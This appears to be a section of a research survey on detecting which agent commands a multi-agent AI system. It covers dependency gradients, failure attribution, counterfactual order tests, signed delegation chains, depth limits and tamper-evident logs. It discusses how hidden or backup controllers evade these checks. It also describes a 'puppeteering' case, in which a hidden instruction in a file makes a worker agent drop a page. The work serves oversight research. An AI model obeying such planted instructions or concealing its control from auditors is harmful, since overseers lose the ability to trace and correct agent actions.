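Agents can depend on one another without exchanging orders at all. Gang Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, measured this in three simulated agents that learned to push a box around obstacles to a target. Each agent was a small neural network that could see the others' positions and speeds. The measure starts with a gradient, ∇ij, which is how strongly agent i's action responds to a small change in agent j's state. An agent's dependency value is then

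Dᵢ = Σ (|∇ji| − |∇ij|)

where the sum covers all the other agents j. It is the total amount by which others depend on agent i, minus the amount by which agent i depends on them. The values always add up to zero, and the agent with the highest one counts as the leader.

In a run of 50 steps, agent 1 led while the group pushed the box straight up. Agent 2 led from step 12 to step 37, when the box had to pass between two obstacles, and agent 1 led again on the final stretch. When the researchers moved the target from the left to the right, agent 3 led the middle phase instead. The networks' starting values also affected which agent led. With the target on the left, agent 1 led throughout in three of six training runs, while the lead switched between agents in the other three. A score from one moment or one training run would therefore describe such a group poorly.

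The measure fails the relay requirement in the 12-worker example. Suppose every direct dependence has a strength of 1. In the star, the controller scores 12 and each worker scores −1. With a single relay, the 12 workers respond to the relay and only the relay responds to the controller. The relay then scores 12 − 1 = 11 and the controller scores 1, so the measure would identify the relay as the leader.

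Including indirect dependence corrects this. If the relay responds to the controller, and a worker to the relay, each with strength 1, the worker's indirect response to the controller is 1 × 1 = 1. The controller's value becomes 13, the relay's stays at 11, and each worker's falls to −2. If the controller were split into three unlinked peers, each would still score 4. Adding their values gives the original 12, but only an observer who already suspects a common controller would add them.

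Gang Chen and colleagues measured how agents respond to each other's positions, not whether they obey each other, so an agent that blocks everyone's way could score highly. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* describes an example from a collective drawing game that humans played at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. One participant left his square black and did nothing more. Everyone else soon rearranged their patterns around it, though he had given no instructions and apparently didn't know how important he was until someone told him.

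Gradients also require access to the networks' internal values, and they only work for inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Positions can change this way, but there is no tiny step from "French" to "German", so replacing a whole message is more practical for language-model agents.

### Finding the agent behind a failure

When a group of agents fails at a task, developers want to know which agent was responsible. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems, and three experts labelled the agent and the step at fault. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts worked from the logs and did not test any corrections, so the labels are judgements about what a correction would have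 done.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to identify the same agents and steps. It did best at naming the agent when it saw the whole log at once, and best at naming the step when it read the log one step at a time:

| | Best method | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agent | 53.5% | 20.6% |
| Correct step | 14.2% | 11.6% |

The percentages are averages over algorithm-assembled systems and one hand-designed system. Reading the log clearly helped identify the agent but was hardly better than chance for identifying the step.

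Later work suggests that incomplete logs were part of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues' logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Mengzhuo Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with both inputs and outputs. Of their methods that only read the logs, the best found the right agent 65.9 per cent of the time and the right step 30.3 per cent of the time. When they removed the inputs, accuracy fell to 56 per cent for agents and 19 per cent for steps. Inputs matter for relays too, because we can't judge what an agent added to a message without seeing what it received.

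Letting the method rerun the system to test its hypotheses raised accuracy only slightly, to 66.7 per cent for agents and 33.3 per cent for steps. These scores may understate the value of intervention because they measure agreement with human labels. The experts' first answers had differed in a fair number of cases, and a repair that worked at a step other than the labelled one would have counted as wrong.

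A method can also score well against human labels by using a shortcut. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step gave the correct answer 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing test sets. On failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm, this strategy did little better than chance. To avoid relying on judgement, *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a run up to a chosen point and inserts one error. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, this has produced 12,326 labels with a known source of error.

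Even perfect failure attribution would often identify the wrong agent for an overseer who wants to find the controller. If worker 5 misreads a number and ruins the report, it caused the failure but commands no one. In the hand-designed system in Zhang and colleagues' study, an orchestrator directed the other agents, but the web-browsing agent made decisive errors most often. Failure attribution is useful here mainly for its method of restoring a run and changing one action. To find a controller, the overseer has to count how many other agents then act differently, whether or not the task succeeds.

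### Similar agents and backup controllers

Agents that run on the same model may act alike without being told to. If a controller orders a translation into French and all 12 workers produce French, they may have obeyed, or they may all have noticed that the client is in Paris. The shared model and the client's address are common causes of the workers' choices, and a log that shows an order followed by 12 matching actions isn't enough to rule them out.

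Withholding the order and changing it give different information about such cases. The table shows how many workers would act differently in each test, ignoring random variation:

| Situation | Order withheld | Order changed to German |
|---|---|---|
| The workers rely on the controller | 12 | 12 |
| Ten workers would choose French anyway but obey orders | 2 | 12 |
| A backup sends the same plan if the controller is silent | 0 | 12 |
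| The workers ignore the controller and all choose French | 0 | 0 |

Withholding the controller's order shows how much difference it made in this case, while changing the order shows how much power the controller has. An overseer worried about concentrated power should look mainly at the second column. In the second row, the order made little difference because the workers already agreed with it, but they would also have followed a different one.

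Both tests can miss a controller that has a backup. Suppose controllers A and B hold the same plan, and each corrects any order from the other that departs from it. Changing one controller's order has no lasting effect because the other restores it. Each seems powerless when tested alone, but changing both plans redirects all 12 workers.

The remedy is to test agents in combination and divide the effect between them. A Shapley value does this by adding the agents in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. In either order, the first of A and B to be added redirects nobody and the second adds 12 workers, so each gets an average of 6. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses estimated Shapley values for steps that interact, but has so far checked them only on artificial examples with known causes.

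Testing combinations of agents takes many runs. A group of 14 agents has 91 pairs, which would need 910 runs at ten runs per pair, and 16,384 possible subsets. Worker-only reach can shorten the list of candidates, since an agent that can reach only one worker is unlikely to be directing all 12, unless it is one of several names used by the same controller.

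## Can records of identity and delegation show who is in command?

Changing a controller's orders to see who reacts can take hundreds of runs, so checking a record that agents create as they work would be an easier way to judge who is in command. A complete record of delegation can link an action, through any number of relays, to the person who authorised it. But it can't show whose decision the action carried out, and no widely deployed system yet produces such a record for more than one handover.

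### How a signed chain works

A delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which a task or permission passes from its origin to the agent that acts. Recording the chain requires each agent to have an identity that others can check. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe SPIRE, a system that inspects a running program before giving it a certificate. It checks details such as the account the program runs under and the software image it came from, so another program on the same machine can't get the same certificate just by asking.

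When an agent hands over a task, it signs the handover with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the text has changed since. Otsuka and colleagues call for schemes in which the receiving agent signs too, so that each agent commits itself to the one above it and the one below it.

Each handover may narrow the permissions but not widen them. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the sets of permissions after successive handovers, then

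P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃

which means that each set contains the next. The aim, as Tomašev and colleagues explain, is to keep a compromised agent at the end of a chain from endangering the whole system.

Under this rule, a relay that passes permissions to 12 workers must hold all of those permissions itself, even if it never opens a file. The controller can avoid this by signing each worker's permission directly and using the relay only to deliver it. The graph of delegations, or authority graph, is then a star below the controller, although every message still goes through the relay.

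### One task in two logs

Suppose a user asks a controller to have file 7 translated into German, and a relay that also holds the permission passes the order to worker 5. An ordinary log contains only the middle column of this table.

| Time | Ordinary log | What a delegation chain adds |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | User sends a message to the controller | Delegation 1: read and edit the whole archive until Friday |
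| 10:01 | Controller sends a message to the relay | Delegation 2, under 1: read the archive and add translations |
| 10:02 | Relay sends a message to worker 5 | Delegation 3, under 2: read file 7 and add its translation |
| 10:03 | Worker 5 reads file 7 | Under delegation 3 |
| 10:09 | Worker 5 saves a translation | Under delegation 3 |

If the relay also forwards an order from a second controller at 10:02, the ordinary log no longer shows which order led worker 5 to open the file. An investigator can still follow the delegation chain from 3 to 2 to 1 and find the user. If worker 5 also opens file 8, the ordinary log records this as a routine entry, but the chain shows that delegation 3 didn't cover that file.

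### Why several handovers are harder than one

Many websites and apps use the OAuth 2.0 standard to let a program act for a person without learning their password. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the standard assumes that the person is there to consent and that one program is dealing with one service. An extension for agents puts the user and the agent in separate fields of the same token, or digital pass, so the service can tell them apart when there is only one handover.

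Otsuka and colleagues give two reasons why delegation records fail when an agent passes its task to another agent. No widely deployed token format carries the whole delegation chain in a form that a service can verify, and services describe permissions in different terms. If the controller's token grants "edit" and the worker's grants "files.write", a service can't automatically tell whether the permission has narrowed.

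A system could put one token inside another, but Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents can't change after it is issued. They propose a live graph of delegations that the system checks at every request. An agent may open a file only if a chain of delegations connects the agent to a person who may open that file, and only while the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. When a delegation expires, access ends at the next check.

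A worker in this design needs only one valid chain of delegation, so withdrawing a relay's delegation cuts off only the workers that have no other chain. These are the workers below the relay in the dominator tree. The dominator tree of an authority graph therefore shows which workers an overseer would cut off by revoking one agent's permissions.

Practice is well behind these designs. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses a combination of existing identity standards in production, but the security analysis in the draft that adapts those standards to AI agents is still marked "TODO". They also cite a 2026 survey by the software vendor Gravitee, in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having independent identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared keys. If 12 workers share a key, they may appear in the log as one agent, the opposite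 of one controller appearing as several peers.

### How much of the chain survives

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define two measures of how well a record preserves responsibility:

Attribution completeness = (actions whose full chain the record shows) ÷ (all relevant actions)

Attribution chain depth = (sum of the recovered chain lengths) ÷ (all relevant actions)

They measure a recovered chain from the agent that acted towards the person who started the task, and stop at the first gap. Suppose each of the 12 workers takes one action, and the full chain is worker, relay, controller, user:

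| What the record shows | Completeness | Chain depth |
|---|---|---|
| The full chain for all 12 actions | 1 | 4 |
| The full chain for nine actions, only worker and relay for three | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Only worker and relay for all 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the worker for all 12 | 0 | 1 |

Chain depth is hard to interpret on its own. A value of 3 could come from a perfect record of the original star (worker, controller, user) or from a record of the relay system that always omits the user. Nian and colleagues therefore make completeness a condition of auditability and treat chain depth only as a diagnostic.

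A relay lowers completeness and raises chain depth even if logging is no worse than before. Suppose each link in the chain has an independent 80 per cent chance of being recorded. In the star, an action has two links, so completeness averages 0.8² = 0.64 and chain depth averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. A relay adds a third link, so average completeness falls to 0.8³ = 0.51 and average chain depth rises to 2.95. An overseer who took greater chain depth as a sign of better records would prefer the system with the relay, even though its records lead back to the user less often.

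An auditor also needs to know the true chain to check completeness, and this is possible in a controlled test but usually not in a live system. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all their criteria on a single deployed system.

### Test results

Nian and colleagues do report tests of individual parts, all using tools they developed themselves. One tool, Aegis, intercepts each call an agent makes to an outside tool, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human, and writes a signed record. Across 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, very little compared with the one to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond. Aegis records which agent made the call and in which session, but only part of the delegation chain above that agent. The 8.3 milliseconds therefore don't include the time needed to record a complete chain, which Nian and colleagues list as an open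 problem.

Mishra and Sharad come closer with a gateway that labels every tool call with a delegation number and records which delegation it came from. They compared this gateway with three ways of reconstructing delegations from ordinary logs, using simulated activity by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents.

One method groups events by trace, a label that links an event to those it caused. It recovered a median of 6 per cent of a delegation's events when agents worked on several subtasks in parallel, and 4 per cent when they often retried failed steps. A typical delegation was split across 35 unconnected groups of events in the first case and 55 in the second.

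The other two methods also used timing, and both had a median recall of 100 per cent. Recall does not penalise a method for including unrelated events, so putting the whole log into a single group would also give a recall of 100 per cent. When agents created other agents, one method left a median of 10,856 groupings that fitted the log equally well. It is unclear which method this was, because the paper's text and results table differ.

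The gateway got every delegation right, which was guaranteed because it had attached the labels itself. The perfect score covers only events that passed through the gateway, about 80 per cent of those in the simulation.

### Points where someone must accept liability

Even a complete record doesn't determine who is responsible for a mistake at the end of a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose assigning responsibility one link at a time. If worker 5 ruins a translation, the user holds the controller responsible, the controller holds the relay responsible, and the relay holds the worker responsible. Each agent checks the one directly below it and sends a signed report upwards, so the controller has to judge how well the relay checks the worker. The relay's signature proves that the relay wrote the report, but not that the report is true. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a trusted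 third party to certify the relay's checking.

For long delegation chains, Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. The user gets one request if the firebreak makes the relay ask, but 12 if it makes every worker ask. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without much thought. They suggest stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database.

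The proposal is untested, and it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI agent to accept liability. Otsuka and colleagues point out that agents have no legal personhood and that no jurisdiction has yet established a liability framework for autonomous agents. In practice, a person or company would have to accept liability on the agent's behalf. If one company runs the controller, the relay and the workers, moving liability between them changes nothing. A pure relay also seems a poor place for a firebreak because it would answer for decisions it didn't make. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar danger that a company might place people in a chain to absorb the blame without giving them real control.

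### Limiting the number of handovers

A simpler rule, which Ibrahim and Li call depth-bounded delegation, gives each permission a number K that limits how many more times agents may pass it on. If a user gives the controller a permission with K = 0, only the controller may use it. With K = 1 the controller can authorise workers directly, and with K = 2 it can authorise relays or managers, which can then authorise workers.

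A bound of K = 1 therefore allows the star, which has the highest possible GRC score for hierarchy, and prevents a relay from passing on permissions. It doesn't limit breadth, since the controller could still authorise 1,000 workers. But a depth bound combined with a cap of six direct subordinates per agent limits the size of the group. With K = 2, the controller could have at most 6 + 36 = 42 agents below it.

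Ibrahim and Li leave the bound out of their main model but explain how to add it by defining a separate relation for each number of handovers up to K. An agent would then qualify if any chain of K or fewer handovers reached it. K therefore limits rooted depth in the authority graph, not relative depth.

Some products already limit delegation this way. According to *MS-Eval*, only the orchestrator can delegate in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. This corresponds to K = 1, counting from the user, while *Orchestral AI* allows deeper nesting. The limit in the coding tools comes from the list of tools each agent receives, not from a signed permission, so it leaves no delegation record for an auditor to check.

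Such limits count only authorised handovers. If all 12 workers already have permission to edit the archive, worker 1 can ask worker 2 to redo a file, worker 2 can ask worker 3, and so on through 11 requests. None of these requests counts against K, because none transfers permission. Advice doesn't count either, nor does a plan in a shared file. A group can therefore obey a nesting limit of one and still have long chains of influence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving trusted agents standing permissions for routine, low-risk work, which would make requests that transfer no permission more common.

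### Authority without the decision

Suppose file 7 contains a hidden instruction to leave out the last page, and worker 5 obeys. The worker's certificate is valid, every signature is correct, and the worker has permission to save a shortened translation. The chain of delegation leads back through the relay and the controller to the user, but none of them decided to drop the page. Otsuka and colleagues call this "puppeteering". Mishra and Sharad state that their records attribute an action to the delegation it happened under, whether or not anyone intended it.

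Authority records can also miss an agent that directs apparent peers. Suppose a user separately authorises three peers, each with four workers, and all three peers follow a plan written by another agent that has no permissions. The authority graph has the user at the top, then the peers, then the workers, but it omits the agent that wrote the plan. With the user counted as a node, GRC is 0.947, and it would be the same if the three peers made every decision independently. An authority graph has a clear top whenever one person granted all the permissions, so a high score on it is weak evidence that one agent is in control.

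An auditor could learn more about decisions from a record that included the content of orders, by comparing what the relay received with what it sent. Mishra and Sharad deliberately leave prompts out of their records, which protects privacy but makes this comparison impossible. As a compromise, the records could store a hash of each order, a short code calculated from its text. Matching hashes would show that the relay had forwarded an order word for word, without revealing the text.

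Comparing hashes would catch only exact copies, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. A relay that faithfully reworded each order would look like a manager. Someone with access to the log could also guess a short order, such as "translate file 7 into German", by hashing likely sentences and looking for a match.

### The costs in privacy and overhead

The pattern of who contacts whom stays visible even when the content of messages is hidden. Otsuka and colleagues observe that each credential check leaves a record of who requested it and when, and that together these records form a detailed map of an organisation's agents. Investigators need to link these events, but protecting privacy requires keeping them unlinked, and Otsuka and colleagues know of no framework that does both. The conflict is especially direct for measures of hierarchy because the command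 graph is itself such a map.

Companies may also want to keep part of the chain secret. Tomašev and colleagues mention an intermediary that doesn't want its client to know who its suppliers are. It could send the client a signed summary of the suppliers' work, but the client would then see a chain that ends at the intermediary, however many agents were below it.

The added delay and storage look manageable, though the evidence comes from small tests. Mishra and Sharad's gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95 per cent of calls and increased the size of each log entry by 72 per cent, from 341 to 588 bytes. Their simulation allowed for up to 2 million delegations a day with up to 500 events each. At that rate, the larger entries would add 247 gigabytes a day, or about 25 megabytes per user. They expect the overhead to be higher in full-scale use.

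More elaborate checks, such as cryptographic proofs that an agent ran a program correctly, would cost more. Tomašev and colleagues worry that careful verification could become a luxury, and suggest skipping it for short, low-risk tasks.

Strict rules can also make the record less complete. Otsuka and colleagues argue that if a company blocks every agent without approved credentials, some employees will move their agents to unapproved channels, where nothing gets logged. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens. Organisations in the Gravitee survey were actively monitoring or securing an average of only 47.1 per cent of their agents, so many records would have large gaps anyway.

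### What an incomplete record is good for

Agents outside the scheme leave no delegation record, so a missing record between two agents is weak evidence that neither commands the other. Mishra and Sharad's gateway reduces the uncertainty a little by marking an action as "unbound" if it arrives without a delegation, so an auditor can tell that the action reached the gateway but that its authority was unknown. An action that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry, and an auditor can notice the gap only by comparing the log with a list of the tools that should have been in use.

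Log entries are stronger evidence if nobody could have changed them. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. Nian and colleagues rank this above a log that merely forbids deletions, and signed entries higher still. Entries have to be signed when they are written, because a signature added a week later can't show that nobody edited the log during that week.

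If the log is lost altogether, the agents' text may still contain some evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, its accuracy in identifying agents was only 22 to 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. If a relay reworded an order, the method would presumably identify the relay, because it detects which agent produced the words.

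An incomplete chain can still help an overseer decide where to look first. Suppose the record connects nine of the 12 workers to one controller but does not show who authorised the other three. The overseer can revoke the nine known permissions at once and save the behavioural tests, which take more work, for the other three.
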